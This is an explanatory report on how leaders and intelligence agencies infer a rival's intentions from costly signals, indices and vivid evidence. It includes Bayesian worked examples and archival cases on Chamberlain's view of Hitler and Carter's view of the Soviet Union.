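# Vivid discoveries and costly signals in leaders' judgments of an adversary's intentions

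## What costly signals and vivid discoveries are

Scholars of international relations have long studied how governments work out what their rivals want. In one hypothetical case, a government's rival has signed a treaty to cut missile forces, and the government's inspectors have watched the rival's crews saw up the missiles. The same week, an analyst brings in a satellite photograph of a large building that the rival never declared and whose purpose is not yet known. The government must decide what the rival is planning, but the two pieces of evidence support opposite conclusions.

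Signalling theorists, who draw on game theory, advise leaders to trust acts that would have been too costly for a state with other aims, and to discount the rest. Political psychologists predict that in practice leaders often rely on whatever is striking, concrete and personal, even if it cost the rival nothing. The advice seems to favour the sawn-up missiles and the prediction seems to favour the photograph, though the contrast isn't clean, because a secret building is costly too.

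### Intentions, capabilities and resolve

In this literature, a state's intentions are what it plans to do about the existing order. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) sorts them into three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders, like a government with a timetable for annexing its neighbour. An opportunistic state would welcome a change in its favour and may have plans for one, but it holds back while it expects to lose a lot by acting. For example, it would take a disputed island if the other side's navy were busy elsewhere. A status quo state wants only to keep the relative power it has, like a government that fortifies a border it has no wish to move.

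Intentions are different from motives. A state might plan to seize a buffer province only because it fears invasion, and the plan would still be expansionist. The opening situation is also harder to judge than it first appears, because the state could be opportunistic. It could sincerely scrap its missiles this year and put up the building as a hedge, in which case both pieces of evidence would be accurate.

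Capabilities are what a state has the means to do, such as how many missiles it can launch or how much uranium it can enrich. They limit what a state can sensibly plan but don't determine which plan it chooses. For example, a state can use an enrichment plant to make fuel for reactors or material for bombs.

Resolve is the willingness to stand firm or fight over a particular issue. A state may be ready to go to war for one province and want nothing else. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, divides the compatibility of two states' goals into content (how far apart their preferred outcomes are) and intensity (how much a state values each additional share of what they dispute). The bargaining literature usually calls intensity resolve. If either content or intensity is low, the state's demands are small enough for the other side to concede. Yoder's example is the United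 States and China, which bargain over known disputes such as Taiwan while Washington remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider international order. Chinese firmness over Taiwan is good evidence of China's resolve on that issue, but much weaker evidence of its intentions toward the wider order.

States also have opposite reasons to mislead about their resolve and their intentions. A state bargaining over a disputed asset gains by looking more determined than it is, while a state trying to reassure an adversary that its intentions are not hostile gains by looking more accommodating than it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on competition between states for powerful AI, therefore reverses the standard game. In older models, a defender advertises its readiness to fight. In this paper, a state that may soon hold a decisive strategic advantage tries to show that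 it would not use that advantage against another state's sovereignty, hoping to avert a preventive attack.

The missile treaty is an attempt to reassure. The building is neither an attempt to reassure nor a show of resolve, because its owner hoped nobody would see it.

### Signals, indices and cost

A signal is an act or statement, such as a naval parade or a speech, that a state wants observers to see, hoping to change what they believe. An index is evidence that the state did not send as a message and that observers think it would struggle to manipulate. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970).

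Yarhi-Milo gives domestic unrest as an example of an index. Observers who believe in diversionary wars, which shaky governments start abroad to distract their citizens, will read riots in the rival's capital as a warning of aggression, while other observers will draw no conclusion about foreign policy. An index is therefore only as reliable as the theory that connects it to intentions, and members of the same cabinet can hold different theories.

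Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing, so any type of state could make it. The classic example is "We have no territorial ambitions," which states with and without such ambitions can say. A costly signal is informative because a state with other aims would be unwilling to send it. Yoder points out that the signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, while an honest one may lose little by sending it. For example, a state that scraps its landing craft loses only some boats if it never meant to invade the island across the strait, but loses its means of invading if it did.

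Two forms of cost recur throughout the literature. A sunk cost is a resource already spent, such as the money used to raise an army. Tied hands are commitments that make a later change of course damaging, such as a treaty whose inspectors would catch a violation and whose other members would punish it. The verified missile cut in the opening situation contains some of each, since the missiles already given up are a sunk cost and the inspectors who remain could catch a later violation.

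Whether a state meant something to be seen is a separate question from how costly it would have been for a state with different aims. A naval parade is expensive and deliberate, so it is a costly signal but not an index in the sense used here. Riots are an index even though nobody paid to stage them. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a profile of Jervis for fellow political scientists, remarks that scholars now commonly call signals and indices "cheap talk" and "costly signals". That translation does no harm for many purposes, but it does for hidden buildings because it merges the two questions. Snyder's own longer description allows for the distinction, since he says that an index may be hard to fake either because of its cost or because it is so deeply part of what the state is.

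Indices can be manipulated too, as Jervis discussed at length. A government that knows which valleys a rival's satellites photograph can put something there for the rival to find. To the rival it looks like an index, but the government meant it as a signal.

### Vividness

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross published the standard definition of vividness in 1980. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes their definition, in which vivid information tends to catch and hold attention and excite the imagination to the extent that it has three properties.

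The first property of vivid information is emotional interest. A report that missiles are pointing at a leader's own capital is more emotionally interesting to that leader than a report that they are pointing at somebody else's. The second is concreteness, which means that the information calls up an image. A photograph of a particular building with lorries at its gate is more concrete than a sentence about growth in the rival's industrial floor space. The third is closeness, which can be to the senses, in time or in space. Something a leader saw in person this morning, just over the border, is close in all three ways.

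Researchers have several standard ways to vary vividness in an experiment. Blondé and Girandola list comparing pictures with no pictures, concrete words with abstract ones, stories with statistics, and direct with second-hand transmission. Wording alone can make a text much more vivid. In one manipulation, some readers read about a raised probability of an accident, and others about bloody accidents that crush bones.

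*The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a paper on terrorist propaganda, reports an objection to defining vividness by emotional interest and mental imagery, which is that these are effects of a message on its audience and not features of the message. If "vivid" means "gripping to the person who received it", the claim that vivid information sways people is almost true by definition. The paper instead defines vividness by how specific a story is about people, what they did, where they did it and what resulted.

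The objection matters for historical work as well as for laboratory experiments. A historian who finds that a photograph shook a president cannot then use the president's reaction as proof that the photograph was vivid. The historian needs a criterion for vividness that doesn't depend on the reaction, such as whether the evidence was a picture rather than a table, or a meeting rather than a memorandum. The claim that vivid evidence moved the president could then turn out to be false.

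Cost and vividness are separate qualities, so a piece of evidence can have both, either or neither. *The Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people interpret costly signals, observes that the standard models treat costliness as a property of the signal and not of the recipient's perceptions. Vividness, as Nisbett and Ross define it, depends heavily on who the observer is and how close they are to the evidence. For example, an impression of the rival leader across a dinner table is vivid but nearly costless, while an audited count of dismantled missiles is costly but, for most people, dull.

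### Why a secret site does not fit the contrast

The undeclared building was certainly expensive. Its builders paid for the concrete and the machines, and probably also for a remote valley and a separate power supply to keep them hidden. But cost makes evidence informative only if states with different aims would spend differently. An expansionist state might pay for a hidden plant to prepare an attack, and a frightened status quo state might pay for the same plant to keep it safe from bombers, so the expense does not show which kind of state built it.

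Since the owner did not mean anyone to see the building, it is an index and not a signal (unless the owner arranged the discovery). It becomes vivid only on exposure, the moment when a concealed site becomes known to a rival government or to the public, and only if somebody presents it in a gripping form. Exposure often happens in stages. For example, an analyst infers the site from purchase records and enters it as a line in an estimate, a president sees a photograph months later, and the photograph eventually appears on television. The building's vividness changes at each step, though the building itself may stay the same. A concealed AI cluster, meaning a large group of linked AI chips in one or more data centres that a developer uses to train or run AI models, would have the same mixed character.

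A leader who turns hostile after an exposure may be reacting to what the site cost and the capability that the money bought. The leader may also be reacting to the secrecy, which in the opening situation could mean a broken promise, or to the drama of the discovery. The first two reactions could be sensible, so a strong response is not in itself evidence that vividness distorted the leader's judgment.

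A test therefore has to separate the effect of a site's cost from the effect of its dramatic discovery. One way is to compare a leader's reactions to the same site presented differently. Suppose a leader reads a detailed estimate of the site in spring and sees photographs of it in autumn. If the leader's view of the rival shifts only in autumn, and the photographs contain no new facts, then the photographs are the likely cause. Another way is to compare reactions to equally startling discoveries of a cheap shed and an expensive plant. Clean historical examples of either comparison are rare. Photographs usually come with new facts, such as the size of the site or how soon it will be finished, and even a leader who isn't swayed by vividness would react to those.

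### The claim and the evidence that bears on it

Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders and intelligence agencies notice and trust different indicators of a rival's intentions, which she calls the selective attention thesis. In her view, leaders rely on their own expectations and theories and on vivid information, and they may overlook costly signals altogether. Agencies reason from the rival's military inventory because they have the staff and experience to count weapons. She tested the thesis using archival records of British and American judgments of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

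She set it against two rivals. On the behaviour thesis, observers respond to costly acts other than arming or disarming, such as joining a binding institution, invading or leaving a weaker country, or signing an arms control agreement. On the capabilities thesis, they respond to changes in the size of the adversary's forces. A treaty like the one in the opening situation can tell these two apart. If the behaviour thesis is right, opinions should shift when the rival signs. If the capabilities thesis is right, they should shift only when the missiles are actually gone. (A shift at signature, in expectation of the cuts to come, would count for both.)

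The secret building is a much less helpful test because all three theses can predict alarm. The behaviour thesis predicts it if the building breaks an agreement, since cheating is costly behaviour too. The capabilities thesis predicts it if the building adds to the rival's strength, and the selective attention thesis predicts it if photographs count as vivid. A researcher could separate the three by looking at when the alarm began, what reasons people gave for it, and whether leaders and their analysts felt it equally.

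Whether photographs count as vivid in the relevant sense is an open question. In Yarhi-Milo's study, the vivid indicator is a leader's impression of the other side's leaders from meeting them in person. She classes measurements of weapons inventories as abstract and colourless evidence, which leaders are reluctant to use. Judged by its content, evidence of a secret plant belongs with the inventories, and only the way the plant was discovered could make it vivid. One reader of her thesis could therefore expect intelligence agencies to worry about the plant while the leader does not. Another could expect the photograph to draw the leader's attention away from the verified treaty. This report examines the second expectation, which extends her argument to a kind of evidence she did not test.

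Formal theory provides a benchmark for how far each piece of evidence ought to move a careful observer. Archives show what leaders wrote and said as their opinions of an adversary changed, but researchers cannot rerun events without a particular meeting or photograph to see whether it mattered. Laboratory experiments allow a similar comparison by giving one group a vivid message and another a dull one, but their subjects are mostly students and the messages are often about products or health. Survey experiments come closer to the subject; *The Price of Peace* used two to study how members of the American public read signals around the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The closest evidence comes from cases in which a government found a site or a force that a rival had hidden, but cost, secrecy and drama were usually all present in those cases, which makes their effects hard to separate.

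## What theory says an observer should infer

Costly-signalling theory began with the problem of making threats believable. After 1945 the United States had security commitments all over the world and needed others to believe that it would go to war to keep them. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on credible commitments, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the basic solution in the 1950s, which is for a state to tie its own hands so that it can't easily back out.

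Schelling also noted that a threat must come with a promise. In Yoder's account, "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give way. The rival making the threat therefore has to show the limits of its aims as well as how firmly it holds them.

### When an act separates two types of state

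Suppose a rival is either hostile or benign, and only the rival knows which. An act separates the two types if only one of them would choose it. Let *c* be the cost of the act, *b* what a benign state would gain from it and *h* what a hostile state would gain. The act separates them when *h* < *c* < *b*. If it costs less than both gains, both types will do it and the observer learns nothing. If it costs more than both, neither type will do it.

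That condition looks hard to meet for reassurance, because a hostile state gains a lot from a rival's misplaced trust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that costly signals can still work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states play two rounds, simultaneously choosing in each whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits its partner by defecting while the partner cooperates, 0 if both defect, and −1 if its partner exploits it. A hostile state instead gets 2 for exploiting its partner and 1 for mutual cooperation, and its other payoffs are the same. A multiplier, α, sets the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's.

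Suppose each state believes there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and benign states cooperate in round two only with a partner that cooperated in round one. Cooperating in round one lowers a hostile state's payoff by α, since it earns α instead of 2α with a benign partner and loses α instead of getting 0 with a hostile one. But it also gives the hostile state a one-in-three chance of exploiting a trusting partner in round two, which is worth 2/3 on average. So a hostile state will fake cooperation only if α is below 2/3.

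For a benign state, cooperating has a one-in-three chance of gaining an extra α now and 2 later, and a two-in-three chance of losing α, so it comes out ahead on average if α is below 2. First-round stakes between 2/3 and 2 therefore separate the types, and an observer who sees a state cooperate in that range can infer that it is benign.

Offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions, object that cooperative acts either risk too little to be informative or are too dangerous to try. Kydd replies that a range of stakes between these extremes always exists, however deep the distrust, but it can be very narrow. If the chance that the other side is benign is one in ten, the same arithmetic gives a range from 0.2 to 0.25, and a government would have to know a lot about its rival's calculations to pick stakes inside it.

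### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) modelled the two classic kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. In the model, a defender knows how much it values a disputed issue, but a challenger does not. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, the challenger decides whether to press its claim, and the defender, if challenged, fights or gives way. The defender bears sunk costs whatever happens next, but it bears the costs of tied hands only if it gives way to a challenge, for example because voters punish a leader who breaks a public pledge.

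In equilibrium, leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. Yoder explains why this holds for tied hands. A state that means to fight loses nothing by committing itself as strongly as it can, so a half-hearted commitment looks like weakness, and a bluffer would have to risk everything. Leaders in the model also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands create a greater risk of war. Fearon left open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't work in every real case.

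Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. These two binary properties allow four combinations, and the literature had named only two of them.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does following through change the bill? | Example |
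|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the time of the signal | No | Building a base in an ally's territory |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that backs down pays | A public pledge to defend the ally |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Guarding and staffing the base for years |
| Reducible costs | At the time of the signal | Yes, a sender that follows through recovers some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which pay off if war comes |

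Instalment costs can be as large as the sunk costs that come before them. Quek estimates that the specialised infrastructure for storing American nuclear weapons at existing foreign airbases cost $384 million in total, and that a single nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. An observer who looked only at construction would miss much of the signal. But the credibility of future payments depends on the sender's willingness to keep making them. If closing the base would cost more than running it, the observer need not worry that the payments will stop. Otherwise the sender may also need to tie its hands, perhaps with a treaty that obliges it to keep paying.

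Reducible costs work because they make the threat less costly to carry out. Quek compares them to packing your bags before threatening to move out. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which lowered the human cost of a battle without improving the odds of winning it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received a Soviet intelligence report that the United States was preparing its hospitals for casualties, among other items, just before he wrote to propose a settlement. In the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek treats the share of the cost that a state can recover as a parameter. If a state can recover everything, the signal costs it nothing when it ends up fighting and the full amount when nobody challenges it. Tied hands have the opposite pattern, since they cost nothing when nobody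 challenges the state.

These categories also help an observer interpret evidence that nobody sent as a signal. The owner of a secret weapons plant has paid to build it, will go on paying to run and guard it, and recovers value only by using the weapons. The plant is therefore good evidence that the owner takes some future conflict seriously but, like the undeclared building in the opening situation, weaker evidence of who would start it. Civil defence is ambiguous in the same way, because a government that expects to be attacked will build shelters, as will one that plans to attack, although the American air force general Carl Spaatz, whom Quek quotes, thought that Soviet shelter-building could be one of the best indicators of Soviet intentions.

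### Why reassurance usually leaves some doubt

In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser (2010) explains a state's strategy by its motives (security or greed), its military capabilities, and what it knows about its adversary's motives. A state that wants only security can try to reveal this by cutting its forces, passing up easy chances to expand, or buying mainly defensive weapons. A greedy state would lose more by these acts, because they limit its ability to attack.

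Yoder's recent work gives several reasons why acts meant to reassure seldom settle whether a state is hostile. They usually have drawbacks for benign states too. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour is more exposed to another, so it may make only a small cut, which a hostile state could copy without giving up much. Defensive weapons are also a weak signal when they are the most efficient weapons to buy, because many hostile states will want them anyway.

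A rising state's intentions are also hard to infer. A hostile state that expects to be stronger in ten years benefits from cooperating now, because early aggression could provoke others into blocking its rise. Yoder thinks this is why American observers could learn so little about China's later behaviour from its cooperation in the early 2000s.

An observer may also not know which goal an act serves. China's push for control in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or shipping routes. The United States has little at stake in the resources but a great deal in the shipping routes, so the push could be a minor local matter or a serious warning, depending on China's goal.

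For these reasons, a real reassurance is more likely to shift the odds than to prove anything, so an observer needs a way to work out how far they should shift.

### Weighing a secret site against a reassurance

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of hostility after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the rival is hostile than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

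This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the rival is either hostile or merely fearful, leaving out the opportunistic states in between. An observer starts with a 30% chance that the rival is hostile, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The observer then learns of a secret site and thinks that 60% of hostile states and 30% of fearful ones would have built it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 raises them to about 0.86, which is about a 46% chance of hostility.

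Next, the rival offers a costly reassurance, such as dismantling some missiles under inspection. The observer thinks that 20% of hostile states and 60% of fearful ones would do this, so the likelihood ratio is one third. The odds of hostility fall to about 0.29, which is a probability of about 22%. The rival now seems less likely to be hostile than it did before the site was discovered. The order of the two events doesn't change the result, because the likelihood ratios are multiplied.

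A second observer starts from the same point and uses the same likelihood ratios, but gives the site twice its proper weight and the reassurance half its proper weight. These weights are exponents in the formula, so the site's ratio of 2 becomes 2 squared, or 4, and the reassurance's ratio of one third becomes its square root, about 0.58.

| Chance that the rival is hostile | Proper weights | Site doubled, reassurance halved |
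|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% |
| After the site comes to light | 46% | 63% |
| After the reassurance | 22% | 50% |

Doubling the exponent is the same as counting the site as two separate sites. An official can easily make the mistake of counting the same site more than once after reading about it in an intelligence estimate, seeing the photograph at a briefing and then hearing a foreign minister describe it.

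The calculation also assumes that a state of a given type is as likely to make the reassurance with a secret site as without one. That may be wrong, because a hostile state with something to hide has a special reason to look cooperative. Suppose that, among states with a secret site, 50% of hostile ones and 60% of fearful ones would dismantle the missiles. The reassurance then has a ratio of five sixths and lowers the chance of hostility only from 46% to about 42%. An observer who discounts the missile cut after finding the site could therefore be reasoning well.

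### What the discovery itself adds

The figures of 60% and 30% describe how often each type would build the site, but the observer has learned both that the rival built it and that somebody found it. If hostile states are better at hiding, the observer should also take the discovery into account when judging the rival's type.

Suppose first that any secret site has a 50% chance of being found. A search would then expose sites in 30% of hostile states and 15% of fearful ones, so the ratio is still 2. Now suppose that hostile states hide their sites better, so that theirs have only a 25% chance of being found. A search would then expose sites in 15% of both hostile and fearful states. The ratio is 1, so the discovery is not evidence about intent, however shocking it is. If hostile states hid their sites even better, the discovery would be mild evidence that the rival was merely fearful.

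A search that finds nothing is also evidence. If every site has the same 50% chance of being discovered, a search would find nothing in 70% of hostile states and 85% of fearful ones. Finding nothing should therefore lower the chance of hostility from 30% to about 26%. The drop is small, but an observer who would find a discovery alarming has to accept it. An observer who raises the estimate after each discovery but never lowers it after a clean search will end up overestimating the chance of hostility.

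Finding one site should also change the observer's estimate of the chance that there are others, and whether that estimate rises or falls depends on how good the search was. Suppose a secret programme is equally likely to have one site or four, and each site has a 25% chance of being found. The chance of finding exactly one is 25% for the small programme and about 42% for the large one, so finding exactly one raises the chance that the programme is large from 50% to about 63%. If each site instead had a 75% chance of being found, finding exactly one would lower the chance of a large programme to about 6%, because the search would very probably have found at least two of the four sites.

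An observer can reasonably be alarmed by a discovery without changing their mind about the rival's intentions, because the rival's capabilities may be much larger than anyone thought.

### Disagreement without error

Two careful observers can see the same site and disagree more afterward than before. If one starts with a 10% chance of hostility and the other with 60%, a likelihood ratio of 2 takes them to about 18% and 75%. The gap grows from 50 percentage points to 57, although both have doubled their odds as Bayes' rule requires. Yarhi-Milo therefore distinguishes Bayesian from biased learning by considering observers with identical starting beliefs and equal uncertainty, who should respond alike to the same costly signal if they are Bayesian.

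Even that holds only if they share a theory of the rival. An observer who thinks frightened states build secret sites just as often as hostile ones should stay at 30%. Yarhi-Milo expects hawkish leaders to explain away reassurances, for instance as deception or as a way to save money. In Bayesian terms, a leader who does this is assuming that hostile states would often make the same gesture, which may be true. The explanation becomes an error if the leader adopts it only after the gesture, to avoid changing their mind. If a leader would have read a missile cut as a trick and a refusal to cut as a threat, neither choice could have made the rival look benign.

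A government may also have strategic reasons not to want bad news. In Mei (2025), *Motivated Reasoning in Intelligence Collection*, a target state is unsure how well it would do in a war and can put effort into finding out before a challenger makes it a final offer. If the target already suspects that it is weak, more effort brings it a worse offer, because the challenger expects a target that has confirmed its weakness to accept less, while one that is still unsure might fight. The information would also be of little use to the target, so it does better to put in less effort. Mei concludes that leaders who dismiss pessimistic intelligence may be acting rationally.

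Matt Malis, the discussant when Mei presented the model in September 2025, objected that it covers whether leaders ask for intelligence but not how they treat the intelligence they receive. That is a serious gap, because a leader who has already seen the photograph can't choose not to know. Malis also asked why a pessimistic target wouldn't investigate in secret, where the challenger couldn't see the effort. Another limit is that the model is about the likely outcome of a war, not whether the rival is hostile. It still gives historians a good reason for caution, because a leader who ignores a warning in public may have taken it seriously in private.

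The opposite mismatch may be just as common. If a surprise attack would do ten times as much harm as needless preparation, a government should prepare whenever the chance of attack is above about 9%. So a government that keeps arming after its estimate of that chance has fallen to 22% may have weighed the reassurance properly.

### What overweighting would look like

An estimate of 50% does not show bias on its own. An observer who began at 60% and gave both the site and the reassurance their proper weight would also finish at 50%. To detect overweighting, a researcher needs the observer's estimates before and after each piece of evidence. The researcher also needs to know how likely the observer thought each type of state was to build such a site or make such a gesture, preferably from something the observer wrote before the event. If the observer had called the site twice as likely from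 a hostile state and then moved from 30% to 63%, the weight on the site, meaning the exponent on its likelihood ratio, was 2. Proper weighting would give every piece of evidence an exponent of 1.

A researcher can come close to this in the laboratory. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. The experimenters had assigned the types, so they knew that a cooperative move came from a benign player less than 60% of the time at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% of the time at the highest. The players' trust also rose with the stakes, as it should have, but many players were too pessimistic. Some benign players defected even in conditions where they stood to gain by cooperating. After seeing a partner cooperate, these players raised their estimate of the probability that the partner was benign by 19 percentage points on average, compared with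 25 for those who had cooperated. They also guessed the partner's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

Nothing in that experiment was vivid, so it is hard to attribute the 50% estimate to vividness. An observer who is simply suspicious would also give too much weight to a threatening site and too little to a reassurance. Researchers can tell the two biases apart only in cases where the vivid evidence is reassuring or the threatening evidence is dull. Suppose a president tours a suspected missile factory and finds it making tractors. A president who is swayed too much by vivid evidence should become too trusting, while a generally suspicious one should still be too wary. If the threat is instead a column of figures on steel production, the suspicious president should overreact and the one swayed by vivid evidence should hardly notice.

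## How leaders and intelligence agencies judged Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

Neville Chamberlain and Ronald Reagan each found it reassuring to meet an adversary in person. Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and decided that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but by the end of his presidency he was calling its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a friend. These cases might help separate the effect of vividness from that of general suspicion, because the vivid evidence in both favoured trust.

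Yarhi-Milo studied both cases, along with the breakdown of US-Soviet relations under President Jimmy Carter. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), published a year after her article, covers the same three cases.

### How the study works

Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former policymakers and intelligence officials. For the American agencies' views, she read the passages on intentions in National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint reports. The CIA counts more than 550 declassified estimates on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe from 1946 to 1985. For Britain, she used the reports of the Chiefs of Staff, which combined the work of the three armed services' intelligence branches.

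The selective attention thesis combines two hypotheses. The subjective credibility hypothesis holds that leaders' judgments of intentions depend on their expectations, theories and vivid impressions. The organisational expertise hypothesis holds that intelligence agencies infer intentions from whatever they know most about, usually weapons.

The article puts expectations and vividness under one hypothesis, although they are different mechanisms. If a leader dismisses a costly act because of earlier beliefs, the case fits the subjective credibility hypothesis but is not evidence about vividness. The book's theory chapter, *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, has a separate vividness hypothesis. It also adds a fourth thesis, on military doctrine, and distinguishes limited from unlimited aims among both expansionist and opportunistic states.

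| | Selective attention | Capabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do leaders and agencies use different evidence? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| What should change their judgments? | For leaders, vivid information and acts that their own theories treat as revealing; for agencies, usually changes in the rival's forces | Costly changes in the size of the rival's forces | Costly acts other than arming or disarming |
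| What reasons should they give? | Leaders cite what they find vivid or credible; agencies cite what they have most expertise in | The rival's forces | The rival's costly acts |

Yarhi-Milo tested each thesis in two ways. She checked for covariation, that is, whether judgments changed at the time and in the direction the thesis predicts. Through process tracing, she looked for the evidence people cited when they explained their judgments. She also compared the leaders with their own intelligence agencies.

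She chose some cases that should have been easy for the rival theses. Germany went from much weaker than Britain to stronger within a few years, so the capabilities thesis should do well there. Gorbachev made a series of very costly concessions, so the behaviour thesis should do well in the Reagan case.

Process tracing is weakened by the fact that people don't always know or reveal what changed their minds. A minister may give the Cabinet the reason most likely to persuade it, and a retired president may remember a friendship better than a briefing. Letters and memoranda from the time are better evidence than memoirs, and the proportion of each varies across the three cases.

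### Chamberlain's Cabinet and Hitler

After Germany left the League of Nations and the disarmament talks in 1933, most British policymakers concluded that Hitler wanted limited changes, such as some territory in central and eastern Europe and the return of some colonies. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was more alarmed. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in eastern Europe, and to do so soon. Much of his evidence was what signalling theorists would call cheap talk, including Hitler's writings and a daily stream of German speeches and broadcasts. He urged his colleagues to listen to what the Germans were telling them.

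In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, arguably in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, took this as fresh proof that Germany would not respect treaties, but Chamberlain and others in the Cabinet still thought that its aims were limited. Chamberlain, by then prime minister, held the same view when Germany annexed Austria two years later. He told colleagues that Hitler's policy was to bring Germans into the Reich and leave other nationalities out, so seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would not fit that policy.

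Sir Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, also set a test, writing in July 1937 that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain until it broke the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet relative to the British one. Both men had therefore recorded in advance what would count against their view. A Bayesian test requires such a record, but historians rarely find one.

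The crisis of September 1938 was over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After the first of three meetings with Hitler, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told ministers that he now had some personal influence over Hitler. Several were sceptical because Hitler had already broken promises. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, was troubled that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war.

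The letter is some of the strongest evidence in the study because Chamberlain wrote it within days of the meeting, to someone he had no political reason to mislead, and gave his impression of Hitler as the reason for his trust. Such an impression need not last, however. Halifax spent three hours with Hitler in November 1937 and told the Cabinet afterwards that the Germans had no policy of immediate adventure, but he changed his mind less than a year later.

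In the winter of 1938–39, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack in the west. Halifax thought the reports agreed with each other too well to ignore, and most of the Cabinet began to doubt that Hitler's plans were limited. Chamberlain preferred Henderson's optimistic dispatches, which relied on Hitler's personal assurances. Chamberlain gave up on Hitler only in March 1939, when Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. He told his sister that he could not deal with Hitler after Hitler had "thrown all of his assurances to the wind".

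Yarhi-Milo argues that the invasion changed Chamberlain's mind partly because it was a personal humiliation as well as a costly act. But Chamberlain's own theory had also ruled the invasion out. A careful Bayesian who was sure that a rival with limited aims would never seize non-German territory would also change their mind at once if the rival seized some, because the likelihood ratio would be enormous. Halifax gave this reason, saying that Germany had used its shock tactics on non-Germans for the first time. The invasion both broke a promise and contradicted Chamberlain's prediction, and we can't tell from the archives how much each contributed to his change of mind.

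The evidence against the capabilities thesis is clearer. German rearmament alarmed British ministers and limited what they could do, but they didn't treat it as their main evidence of what Hitler wanted.

### Carter and his advisers

Carter took office in 1977 hoping for better relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union was expanding and modernising its forces, and American analysts expected that by 1980 or 1981 it would be able to destroy about four-fifths of the silos housing America's Minuteman nuclear missiles. Yet neither Carter nor his two main advisers based their views of Soviet intentions on this build-up. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the hawkish national security adviser, had the most to gain from citing it. In a 1977 report he told Carter that Soviet programmes seemed to be moving towards an ability to fight a nuclear war, but added that he did not know why.

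Brzezinski looked at Soviet conduct instead. In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out the Somali army. That February he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and none of the entries concerned military strength. He soon concluded that the Soviet Union was in Ethiopia as part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was merely exploiting an opportunity and staying within the bounds of acceptable competition. Carter became more distrustful, but in November 1978 he still described Soviet actions in the region as opportunistic.

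Brzezinski and Vance disagreed about an act that was undoubtedly costly. This is a problem for a simple version of the behaviour thesis, in which cost alone makes an act convincing. But their disagreement isn't evidence of bias, because Brzezinski had distrusted the Soviet Union more than Vance did before either took office, and had a different theory of why it intervened abroad.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind. He said on television the next month that it had altered his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his time in office. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna in June 1979, and told Congress that they had come to know each other better "as leaders and as men". When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took the claim as an insult to his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo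 draws here on the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, who argue that Carter exaggerated how much the Soviet action was aimed at him personally.

Carter also had a reason for alarm that did not depend on feeling betrayed. Soviet troops had never before fought directly outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, to restore a friendly regime, and Carter publicly called the invasion of Afghanistan a radical departure from Soviet policy since the Second World War. As with Chamberlain in 1939, the costly act also surprised Carter and affronted him personally.

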